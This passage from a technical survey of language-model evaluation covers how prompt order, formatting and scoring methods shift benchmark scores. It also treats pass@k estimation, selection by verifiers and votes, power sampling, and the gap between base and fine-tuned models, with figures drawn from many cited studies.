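where p(v) is the share of inputs that received label v. For the 2.7-billion GPT-3 model on film reviews, the preferred orders averaged 80.2%, compared with 78.0% for all orders and 89.8% for the best orders according to the true labels. The standard deviation fell from 10.7 to 4.2 points. The method was thus better at avoiding bad orders than at finding the best ones. It also relies on the true labels being fairly balanced.

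Labelled development questions allow a more direct search for a good order of examples. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored up to 128 random orders on 1,000 development questions and tested the best one on 500 separate questions. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to find one with over 98% of the accuracy of the order that scored highest on the test questions. Tasks where the model writes out an answer, such as mathematics problems, needed 64 to 100 orders to reach over 95%. About 250 development questions were enough for both kinds of task.

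These percentages make the search look more effective than it is, because an average order already gets most of the best score. If the best order scores 80% and the average one 75%, picking an order at random gets 94% of the best score on average. The best order for GSM8K also did no better than a random one on MATH, and vice versa.

### Order compared with the choice of examples

Li and colleagues also measured the effects of example choice and example order separately, using open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano. For each task they combined ten sets of examples with ten orders. The standard deviation of scores averaged 1.97 points when they changed the order of a fixed set, and 2.25 points when they changed the set but kept the same ordering rule. The choice of examples therefore mattered only about 14% more than their order. The difference was 46%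 for written answers and 9% for classification.

Some of this variation is noise. Suppose no order is better than any other, but 100 of the 500 test answers are each equally likely to be right or wrong under any given order. The score then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25) = 5 questions, or 1 percentage point. The effects are still far smaller than the 39-point swing on film reviews, partly because that figure compares two extremes. The newer tests also used at least eight examples per prompt instead of four.

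### Punctuation and layout

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents FormatSpread, a program that searches for the best and worst layouts of a prompt. Each field in a prompt has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. A handwritten set of rules lists alternatives for the separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering. Two layouts count as equivalent if they differ only in these details. The examples and their order stay fixed, so any change in the score comes from the layout.

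Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 model runs per task. FormatSpread used 40,000, half to find the best format and half to find the worst. It relies on a method called Thompson sampling, which works in rounds:

1. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, based on the right and wrong answers so far.
2. It draws one value at random from each distribution.
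3. It tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions and updates that format's distribution.

Poor formats soon stop producing the highest draw, so most of the runs go to promising ones. To find the worst format, the program instead tests whichever format has the lowest draw. In a trial with 51,200 runs, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the runs equally among the formats was off by up to 4 points.

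The main results cover 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with one solved example in the prompt. The spreads are in percentage points:

| Spread across 320 formats | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median task | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| Exceeded by a quarter of tasks | 29.2 | 14.8 |
| Largest | 87.6 | 56.2 |

The two columns are not fully comparable. The team used likelihood scoring for LLaMA-2-70B, but they couldn't get the full probabilities for GPT-3.5, so they counted its answer as correct only if the output began with the exact expected answer. That stricter rule tends to widen the spread, so GPT-3.5 might look even steadier under equal scoring. GPT-3.5 is also a post-trained model, while LLaMA-2-70B is a base model run in compressed form. The comparison can't show which of these differences made GPT-3.5 steadier.

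If a model guessed independently on 1,000 yes-or-no questions under each of 320 formats, its best and worst scores would differ by about 9 points through luck alone. Luck can't explain the largest effects, however. On a task with four possible answers, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the format with colons must have systematically steered the model towards wrong answers.

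Sclar and colleagues found no general rule for good formatting. A format that beat another on LLaMA-2-7B also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Improving a format step by step is also unreliable. When they made two small changes in a row, both moved accuracy in the same direction about a third of the time, as expected if the scores were in random order.

### Unreadable answers and changed answers

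A score can drop because the model gives a different answer or because the grading program can no longer read the answer. Sclar and colleagues measured how often a model's output matched any permitted answer, right or wrong. Across tasks and formats, this share correlated with accuracy at 0.64 to 0.76 for two LLaMA-2 models and at least 0.93 for the Falcon models. When the output had to begin with the exact answer, the median spread across ten formats was 12 to 28 points, depending on the model. The spread was still 7.5 points under likelihood scoring, where every answer is readable, so unreadable answers explain only part of it.

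Likelihood scoring can exaggerate how much scores vary between prompts. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven post-trained models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answer freely and a second language model compared it with the answer key, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On MATH, the ordinary grading program already recognised equivalent expressions, and the spread was small under both methods.

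This result may not carry over to base models. They often keep writing after the answer, so the judge needs a rule for which part counts. They are also more likely to give no answer at all, which a lenient judge cannot fix.

Two scoring methods can lead to different conclusions about prompt sensitivity even when nearly all of a model's written answers are valid. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) had Qwen3-8B judge whether products matched a search, and over 99.8% of its written answers were valid labels. Fine-tuning seemed to make the model more sensitive to the wording of the instruction when those answers were scored, but not when likelihoods were used instead. Average accuracy was similar under both methods.

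Results on individual questions can also change while the average stays steady. In the study by Hua and colleagues, human graders reached the same verdict under all 12 templates on 73% of questions, and on only 52% of questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. The gains and losses largely cancelled out. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) attributes 54% of the variation on individual examples to the combination of a particular prompt with a particular example. One prompt is therefore rarely the best for every question.

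### Whether spread has shrunk

The effect of scale depends on the task. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the standard deviation on film reviews fell from 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to 0.6 for the 175-billion one. But on a test of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, it was 7.3 points for the larger model and only 2.9 for the smaller, because the smaller model was at chance under almost any prompt. In *Order Matters*, which tested newer models, sensitivity to order fell from 2.2 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 1.2 for the 7-billion one. The 8-billion Llama 3 model, however, was more sensitive than the 1-billion one.

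Layout can still matter a great deal to large models. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 different characters to separate the examples in a prompt and changed nothing else. The spread in MMLU scores was 18.3 points for the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B and 16.1 for the 70B version. On a commonsense test, the spread was 29 points for the smaller model and 40 for the larger. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 33.0% with question marks between the examples to 78.6% with "@" signs. The team deliberately used a simple set-up, not one designed to get the best score from any model, so a more careful one might show less variation.

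Recent measurements on base models also show large effects. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and 70B got 91.5% and 90.0% of open-ended questions right, but only 62.5% and 68.5% in multiple-choice form. The gap was 29 points for the 8B model and 21.5 for the 70B. The two forms differ in the kind of question as well as the layout, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of formatting alone. The ASAP result, which comes from a 2026 base model, isolates formatting better.

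Adding a few more examples has not reliably reduced the variation in scores. Zhao and colleagues still found high variation with 16 examples, and when LLaMA-2-70B received five examples instead of one, a quarter of tasks had a spread of at least 31 points. Hundreds of examples may help, since Su and colleagues note that the long-context models tested by Bertsch and colleagues became much less sensitive to the order of the examples at that scale.

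The clearest evidence of improvement comes from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It splits a model's preference for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question, then measures how much these contributions change when the layout does. Across 50 open models, the contributions changed less in larger models than in smaller ones of the same series, and less in nearly all post-trained models than in their base versions. They also changed less when the prompt included solved examples, and the first example usually made the biggest difference. They changed more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Smaller changes went with more consistent answers, but the measure isn't in accuracy points and can't be used to predict how far a test score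 will move.

Choi found that fine-tuning on one task cut sensitivity to the wording of instructions by 54% to 71% in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but produced no reliable change at 8 billion, where sensitivity was already much lower. Post-training and scale tend to make scores depend less on the prompt on average, but scores on some tasks still vary widely.

### Rankings that depend on the prompt

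A change of prompt doesn't affect all models equally, so comparisons between them can depend on the prompt. Sclar and colleagues found that when one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Su and colleagues could put any of the models they compared in first place on MMLU by choosing the separator.

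A fixed prompt can make a larger model look worse than a smaller one from the same family. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 74.5% on 200 multiple-choice questions, while the 72-billion-parameter model scored 54.0%. A tester would need to try other prompts before concluding that the smaller model is better at this task.

Better grading can make rankings more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked four open models on ARC-Challenge under different prompt templates. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.30 with likelihood scoring and 0.92 with a language model as the judge. Sadrieh describes a study of 20 models and 39 tasks by Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), in which paraphrasing the instructions also changed how the models ranked.

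### The mean, the worst and the best prompt

Testers who run several prompts have to decide which number to report. In this invented example, two models answer the same 500 questions under four prompts, and the tester then runs each model's best prompt on 500 new questions. Scores are in per cent:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Worst | Best | Best prompt, new questions |
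|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 60 | 62 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| B | 30 | 45 | 55 | 78 | 52 | 30 | 78 | 75 |

Someone who will pick one of these prompts without testing it should choose model A, which has the higher mean score. A also has the higher worst score, which matters to a company whose customers will word their requests unpredictably. But model B has more skill, because its best prompt gets much better answers than any prompt gets from A.

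The mean and worst scores lie below the model's skill, but they are poor lower bounds because they depend on which bad prompts the tester included. Adding ten confusing prompts would lower B's mean without changing B. Extra bad prompts can't lower the best score. However, B's best score of 78% may be partly due to luck in the choice of prompt, so the tester should use B's 75% on new questions. Subtracting the usual allowance for sampling error gives a lower bound of about 72%.

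The tester has to use one prompt, or one rule for choosing prompts, for all the new questions. If B solves some questions only under prompt 2 and others only under prompt 4, counting every question B solved under any prompt would give a total above 78%. But the tester would then be using the answer key to choose the prompt for each question, and the total would measure B's score with four attempts per question and a perfect selector.

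## Repeated sampling and picking the best answer

Researchers can give a model more attempts at a question by trying several prompts or, more commonly, by sampling repeatedly from one prompt at a temperature above zero. A question counts as solved under pass@k if any of the k samples is correct, while a best-of-n score also depends on how well the selector recognises a correct answer.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex models, which are GPT models trained further on public code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They also introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten programming problems with unit tests. Codex-S, a version fine-tuned on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems (pass@100). Submitting only the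 sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5% (best-of-100). The two 100-sample scores would be equal only if the selection method picked a correct program whenever there was one.

### Estimating pass@k

If a single sample has probability p of being correct, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The tester doesn't know p. Drawing exactly k samples and checking whether any is correct gives a fair estimate but a noisy one, because each problem contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead drew n samples, usually 200, counted the number c that were correct, and calculated

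pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. Each group consists of k independent samples, so it has no correct answer with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The average over all groups has the same expected value, which makes the estimate unbiased.

Suppose 2 of 200 samples are correct. A group of 100 misses both with probability

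C(198, 100) / C(200, 100) = (100 × 99) / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.249

so the estimate of pass@100 is about 75%.

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. This looks reasonable, since 63% is the right answer if p is exactly 1%. But c/n is only an estimate of p, and it varies from run to run. If p really is 1%, the two formulas give these results:

| Correct samples out of 200 | How often this happens | Simple formula | Unbiased formula |
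|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 27% | 39% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 63% | 75% |
| 3 | 18% | 78% | 88% |
| 4 | 9% | 87% | 94% |

The simple formula averages about 55% over all possible counts, and the unbiased one averages 63%. The simple formula's estimate is too low because it treats the k samples as draws with replacement. A hundred draws with replacement from 200 samples include only about 79 different samples on average. Chen and colleagues found that the gap did not fully close even when n was more than five times k, so a model could seem to improve just because the tester drew more samples.

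For a whole benchmark, the tester has to apply the formula to each problem and then average the results. If a model has a 20% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half the benchmark and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 10%. Putting 10% into the formula for pass@10 gives 65%, but the correct figure is 45%.

The best temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Higher temperatures make individual answers worse but more varied, which helps when only one of them has to be right.

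### What it means to find no correct answer

If a model fails a problem in all 1,024 samples, its success rate on that problem could still be above zero. A model with success rate p fails every time with probability (1 − p)¹⁰²⁴, which equals 5% when p is about 0.29%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%. When every sample fails, dividing 3 by the number of samples gives approximately this upper bound.

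A success rate of 0.1% is well within this limit. A model with that rate has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, but would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 10,000 samples. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) points out that no finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

The limit also applies only to the prompt, temperature, length limit and grader that the tester used. A model that never solves a problem in one format may solve it regularly in another.

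### Lucky guesses

Repeated sampling raises the guess floor as well as the score. If one guess is correct with probability g, the floor after k independent guesses is 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ. The table shows it for a four-choice question and for an AIME problem, which has 1,000 possible answers, if every answer is equally likely:

| Attempts | Four-choice question | AIME problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.1% |
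| 16 | 99% | 1.6% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 64% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Pass@16 is therefore nearly useless for four-choice questions, and pass@1,024 is weak evidence of a model's skill on the AIME unless the tester also checks the reasoning behind the correct answers. Real models don't guess uniformly. A model that guesses small whole numbers more often would score higher by chance on problems with small answers and lower on other problems.

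Programs are much harder to guess, because the model has to write many tokens that work together. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem from the Pythia family of base models. The 160-million-parameter model solved 0.27% of problems from MATH with one sample and 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, all eight Pythia models scored zero, including one with 12 billion parameters.

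The team suspected that Pythia had seen too little code in training. The difference in guess floors could also be part of the explanation. If a model writes the correct number once in 5,000 samples, for whatever reason, it has an 86% chance of writing it at least once in 10,000. A score of 57% for such a small model is therefore weak evidence that it can reason through most of these problems.

Testers can reduce the effect of luck by requiring more than one success. The strictest version requires all k samples to be correct, as when Qin and colleagues counted the tasks that a model solved in all eight runs. If c of n samples are correct, the unbiased estimate of the probability that all k samples are correct is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Random guessing on a four-choice question would get four out of four samples right only 0.4% of the time.

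A looser rule sets a minimum number of correct answers. Requiring at least 5 out of 1,024, rather than just one, lowers the chance of passing an AIME problem by guessing from 64% to 0.4%. A model that solves the problem 1% of the time would still pass about 98% of the time. The rule doesn't help if the model repeatedly gets the right number through the same faulty reasoning.

### How coverage grows with more samples

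Brown and colleagues call pass@k "coverage". On CodeContests, the coverage of the small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of real software bugs, the coverage of the post-trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%.

For many models and tasks, coverage c followed a curve of the form

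log c ≈ a kᵇ

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the benchmark. Suppose coverage is 10% with one sample and b is −0.3. The curve then gives 32% with 10 samples, 56% with 100, 75% with 1,000 and 86% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in samples adds a substantial but eventually shrinking amount. The formula is an approximation, and it fitted some results poorly, including those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

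The rise is slow even though the chance of failing any single problem falls exponentially with the number of samples. A model with a 50% success rate on a problem has only a 0.1% chance of failing ten times in a row. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this slow rise to the hardest problems. The easy ones are solved after a few samples, leaving a long tail of problems with tiny success rates. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate after k samples is 1/(k + 1). This is 9% after 10 samples and 1% after 100, so dividing the failure rate by ten takes about ten times as many samples.

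This explanation also leads to a way to predict pass@k without drawing k samples. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate how success rates are distributed across problems and then calculate pass@k from that distribution. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each problem. They also draw more samples on hard problems, which determine the result at large k. Their predictions were closer to the true values from 10,000 samples per problem than those made by extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Extending the line can fail because the pattern at small k may not continue.

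The prediction still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. With 16 samples per problem, problems with success rates of 0.1% and 0.001% will both almost always show no successes. With 1,000 samples, the chance of at least one success is 63% for the first and 1% for the second. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n samples per problem generally do not determine pass@k for k above n, even with an unlimited number of problems.

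They measured this uncertainty using the released data from *Large Language Monkeys*. With 16 samples per problem, the failure rate at k = 1,000 was uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600 across four combinations of model and benchmark. With 64 samples, the uncertainty nearly vanished in one case and fell to about 3% on MATH. A forecast of pass@1,000 from 16 samples may be accurate, but testers should report it as a forecast that depends on a model of problem difficulty, because n samples directly measure pass@k only for k up to n.

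Extra samples also can't make up for a small number of problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, calculated that 10,000 samples of one problem are about as useful as two samples from different problems for estimating a model's average accuracy on GSM8K or MATH. Most of the variation comes from differences in difficulty between problems, which resampling one problem cannot average out.

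### Answer keys and unit tests as selectors

With an answer key, one can identify a correct sample whenever there is one, but the result still depends on the program that compares answers with the key. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-14B's base version led its instruction-tuned version by 10.8 points at pass@20 on MATH-500 under one grader, and by 0.8 points when another grader scored the same answers.

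A proof checker is the best kind of automatic selector. It needs only the formal statement of the theorem to check a proof, and it accepts only valid proofs. Unit tests are less reliable because they check only some inputs, so they can accept wrong programs. They can also reject correct ones.

Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same program. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they could check had tests that rejected supposedly correct solutions. Repeated sampling can get around some of these wrongful rejections, because another correct program may produce the exact output the tests expect. But it also makes wrongful acceptances more common, because each new sample is another chance for a wrong program to pass.

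Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied incorrect programs that pass the tests used to select them. They selected programs with HumanEval's original tests, then checked them with HumanEval+, a much larger set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed HumanEval+.

More sampling can't make up for tests that accept wrong programs. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program in 5% of samples and a wrong one that passes the tests in 2%. If the tester samples until a program passes, that program is correct with probability 5/7, or about 71%, however many samples the tester is willing to draw. A stronger model whose first attempt is right 80% of the time does better.

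Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and subtracted points for a wrong one that passed the tests. Under this scoring, the best number of samples was often below 10, even if computing was free. Models solve the easy problems in the first few samples, so later samples mostly go to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty was large enough, some models scored best by not answering at all.

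A pass@k score under weak tests is a lower bound on a model's ability to pass those tests, but it may be too high to be a lower bound on the model's ability to write correct programs. Testers can correct for this by regrading the selected programs with more thorough tests.

### Trained verifiers and majority votes

Many tasks have no automatic check. One option is to train a second model to score answers. Cobbe and colleagues proposed this in 2021 for math word problems, and Brown and colleagues cite that work among several studies in which choosing answers with a trained verifier did better than taking a single sample. Another option is a majority vote, which submits the most common final answer and needs no second model.

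Majority voting and selection by a reward model (a model trained to score answers) stop improving long before coverage does. Brown and colleagues tested both, along with a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. When they increased the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best of the three methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

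Voting stops improving accuracy at some point because more samples only make it more certain which answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem in 30% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 40%. A vote over thousands of samples is then almost always wrong, which is worse than taking a single sample. If no wrong answer appeared in more than 10% of samples, the correct answer would win the vote. Voting therefore works better for models whose mistakes are inconsistent.

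Bay and Yearick compared votes with coverage for three post-trained models. Figures are in per cent:

| Model and benchmark | Samples per problem | Single sample | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77 | 87 | 100 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93 | 97 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 27 | 45 | 88 |

In the last row, the vote's accuracy had nearly reached its final level after about 64 samples. Only 20% of the problems had a correct answer in more than half of the samples, so voting picked the correct answer on many problems without a majority.

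A majority-vote score is lower than coverage but easier to interpret. The vote uses only the model's own samples, so its score is a lower bound on what the model can do when it has to submit one answer.

### When the selector knows more than the model

If a trained verifier contains knowledge that the base model lacks, the score measures the two models together. One control is to give the same verifier samples from a much weaker model. If the score hardly changes, most of the knowledge is in the verifier.

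Best-of-n can't raise the single-sample success rate by more than a factor of n, even if the selector has an answer key, because pass@n is at most n times that rate.

The average change in the model's output also has a limit. Statisticians measure such changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the selected answers. To calculate it, let u be the share of the model's answers that the selector ranks below a given answer. For a single sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and its average value of log u is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

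log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is exact if the selector never ranks two answers equally, and an upper limit otherwise. For n = 16 it is 1.84, using natural logarithms, and each doubling of n adds only about 0.7.

A small shift can be enough on a test with few possible answers. Guessing uniformly gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of the right AIME answer, and selecting from 1,024 samples can raise that to 64%. But if a model would write a working program only once in a billion samples, selecting from 1,024 can't raise its success rate above about one in a million. When best-of-n succeeds on long programs, the model's own skill must therefore account for most of the success.

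### Selecting by the model's own probabilities

The model's own probabilities can also be used to pick an answer without adding outside knowledge. In the Codex tests, picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token did better than picking one at random. Picking by total log-probability, which favours short answers, could do slightly worse than random.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, build the preference for probable text into the sampling itself. Their method draws from the power distribution, in which the probability of each complete answer x is proportional to

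p(x)^α

where p(x) is the base model's probability and α is a number above 1. They mostly used α = 4. Raising probabilities to a power sharpens the distribution, so likely answers become more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

Low temperature does something similar but works one token at a time, so the results can differ. Suppose a model can give four answers. One starts with token A and has probability 0.4. The other three start with token B and have probability 0.2 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities of the first tokens, 0.4 and 0.6, and A's share falls from 40% to 31%. With α = 2, the power distribution squares the probabilities of the complete answers, and A's share rises to 57%. Low temperature favours B because B is the more probable first token, although the most probable complete answer starts with A.

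Nobody can calculate the power distribution directly, because there are far too many possible answers to add up. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from such distributions:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
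3. The program calculates how probable the new version is relative to the old one, with both probabilities raised to the power α. It corrects this ratio for how easily the model would produce each version by rewriting the other.
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, the program keeps the new version. Otherwise it keeps the new version with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. After ten rewrites, the model adds the next block and the process repeats.

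The program submits one answer and never consults an answer key. The table compares this with ordinary sampling, with low temperature alone, and with training by GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, on the MATH training problems. HumanEval tests programming and GPQA Diamond tests difficult science. Scores are in per cent:

| Base model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
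|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training did not cover. Low temperature alone accounts for more than 60% of the gain over ordinary sampling in every row of the results. The rest of the gain requires much more computation, since power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens on MATH-500. The largest reported lead over GRPO was 59.8 points on HumanEval, with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. That model was already post-trained, and GRPO had lowered its score on that test.

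Qwen2.5-Math-7B's memorisation of MATH-500 problems could also have helped, because a method that favours highly probable text may also favour memorised solutions. This is less of a concern if the same gains appear on newer problems, but the evidence there is weaker. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the method on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base:

| AIME problems | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
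|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (30 problems) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Power sampling did about as well as greedy decoding on the 2025 problems and slightly worse on the older ones, while using much more compute. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and nearly doubled the share that ended in repetition. Language models assign high probability to repetitive text, so sharpening can make it more common. The sampling used a temperature of 0.6, which already provides some of the benefit of low temperature.

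Later work has made power sampling faster and questioned why it works. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many candidate answers in parallel and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) fine-tuned a base model to match the power distribution much more closely than the samplers do. Fine-tuning gave inconsistent gains, and only for certain models and tasks, though it should have done at least as well as the samplers if the distribution itself were the source of their gains. They concluded that power sampling works mainly by finding answers to which the base model already assigns high probability, which would make it a more elaborate form of choosing samples by their probability.

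## How far fine-tuned models outscore prompted ones

Fine-tuned models usually score higher than the base model does with any prompt the tester has tried. This difference is called the elicitation gap. In recent tests it ranges from a few points on grade-school word problems to more than 40 points on competition problems, though in some comparisons the base model scores higher.

### GPT-3 and the fine-tuned systems of 2020

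OpenAI did not fine-tune GPT-3 for its 2020 paper, so the paper compares a prompted GPT-3 with other models that researchers had fine-tuned. On SuperGLUE, Brown and colleagues put 32 solved examples in the prompt for each task. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 and the best fine-tuned system 89.0. BERT-Large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0. The distance to the best system depended heavily on the task. These are accuracies in per cent:

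| Task | GPT-3, 32 examples | Fine-tuned BERT-Large | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD (fill in a name missing from a news summary) | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
| COPA (choose the likelier cause or effect) | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| WSC (work out what a pronoun refers to) | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
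| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

ReCoRD and COPA are close to ordinary text continuation, but WiC tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which documents rarely state. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on WiC, although its developers tried several phrasings. They noticed that it was also weak on other tasks that involve comparing two sentences, such as RTE.

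GPT-3's score of 49.4% on a two-way test is about what guessing would give, so it sets no lower bound above chance. It also doesn't show that GPT-3 lacked the skill. BERT-Large's 69.6% shows only that a smaller model can learn the task from labelled examples.

The 17-point gap on SuperGLUE reflects both fine-tuning and differences between models. *LoRA* (2021), which presents a way to fine-tune large models with fewer resources, reports that fine-tuning raised the performance of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 significantly above its own few-shot level, so differences between models don't explain the whole gap.

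On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, few-shot GPT-3 outscored every earlier system that answered without looking anything up, including fine-tuned ones. On CoQA, a set of conversations about a passage, it came within a few points of the best fine-tuned models.

### Base and post-trained pairs in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies compare a base model with a further-trained version of it. In *No Second Run* (2026), a team from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI pretrained a base model called 801-30B-A3B, then fine-tuned it and five other base models on the same 6.33 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction-following, with no reinforcement learning. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, with separate versions for mathematics and programming.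 Munjal and colleagues used the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. *The LALA Benchmark*, which has 236 open-ended questions with expert answers, did the same.

In the table, the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 scores come from *No Second Run* and the Qwen2.5 scores from Hassid and colleagues. The Llama 3 and Kimi K2 scores come from Munjal and colleagues, and the DeepSeek V3 scores from *The LALA Benchmark*. No row has identical conditions for both versions, so the last column lists what differed besides the training. Scores are percentages.

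| Test | Model | Examples in base prompt | Samples per question | Base | Trained | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 1 | 67.0 | 82.1 | Temperature, length limit |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 | 1 | 45.2 | 77.4 | Temperature, length limit |
| GSM8K (word problems) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 1 | 87.7 | 96.0 | Temperature, length limit |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 70B | 8 | 20, any correct | 95.4 | 91.5 | Sampling method |
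| MedCalc (medical calculation) | Kimi K2 | 0 | 20, any correct | 76.2 | 70.1 | Sampling method |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 1 | 83.0 | 98.4 | Temperature, length limit |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 10, averaged | 4.8 | 47.9 | Looser answer extraction for base |
| HumanEval (code) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 4 for base, 8 for trained, averaged | 71.8 | 95.4 | Temperature, length limit |
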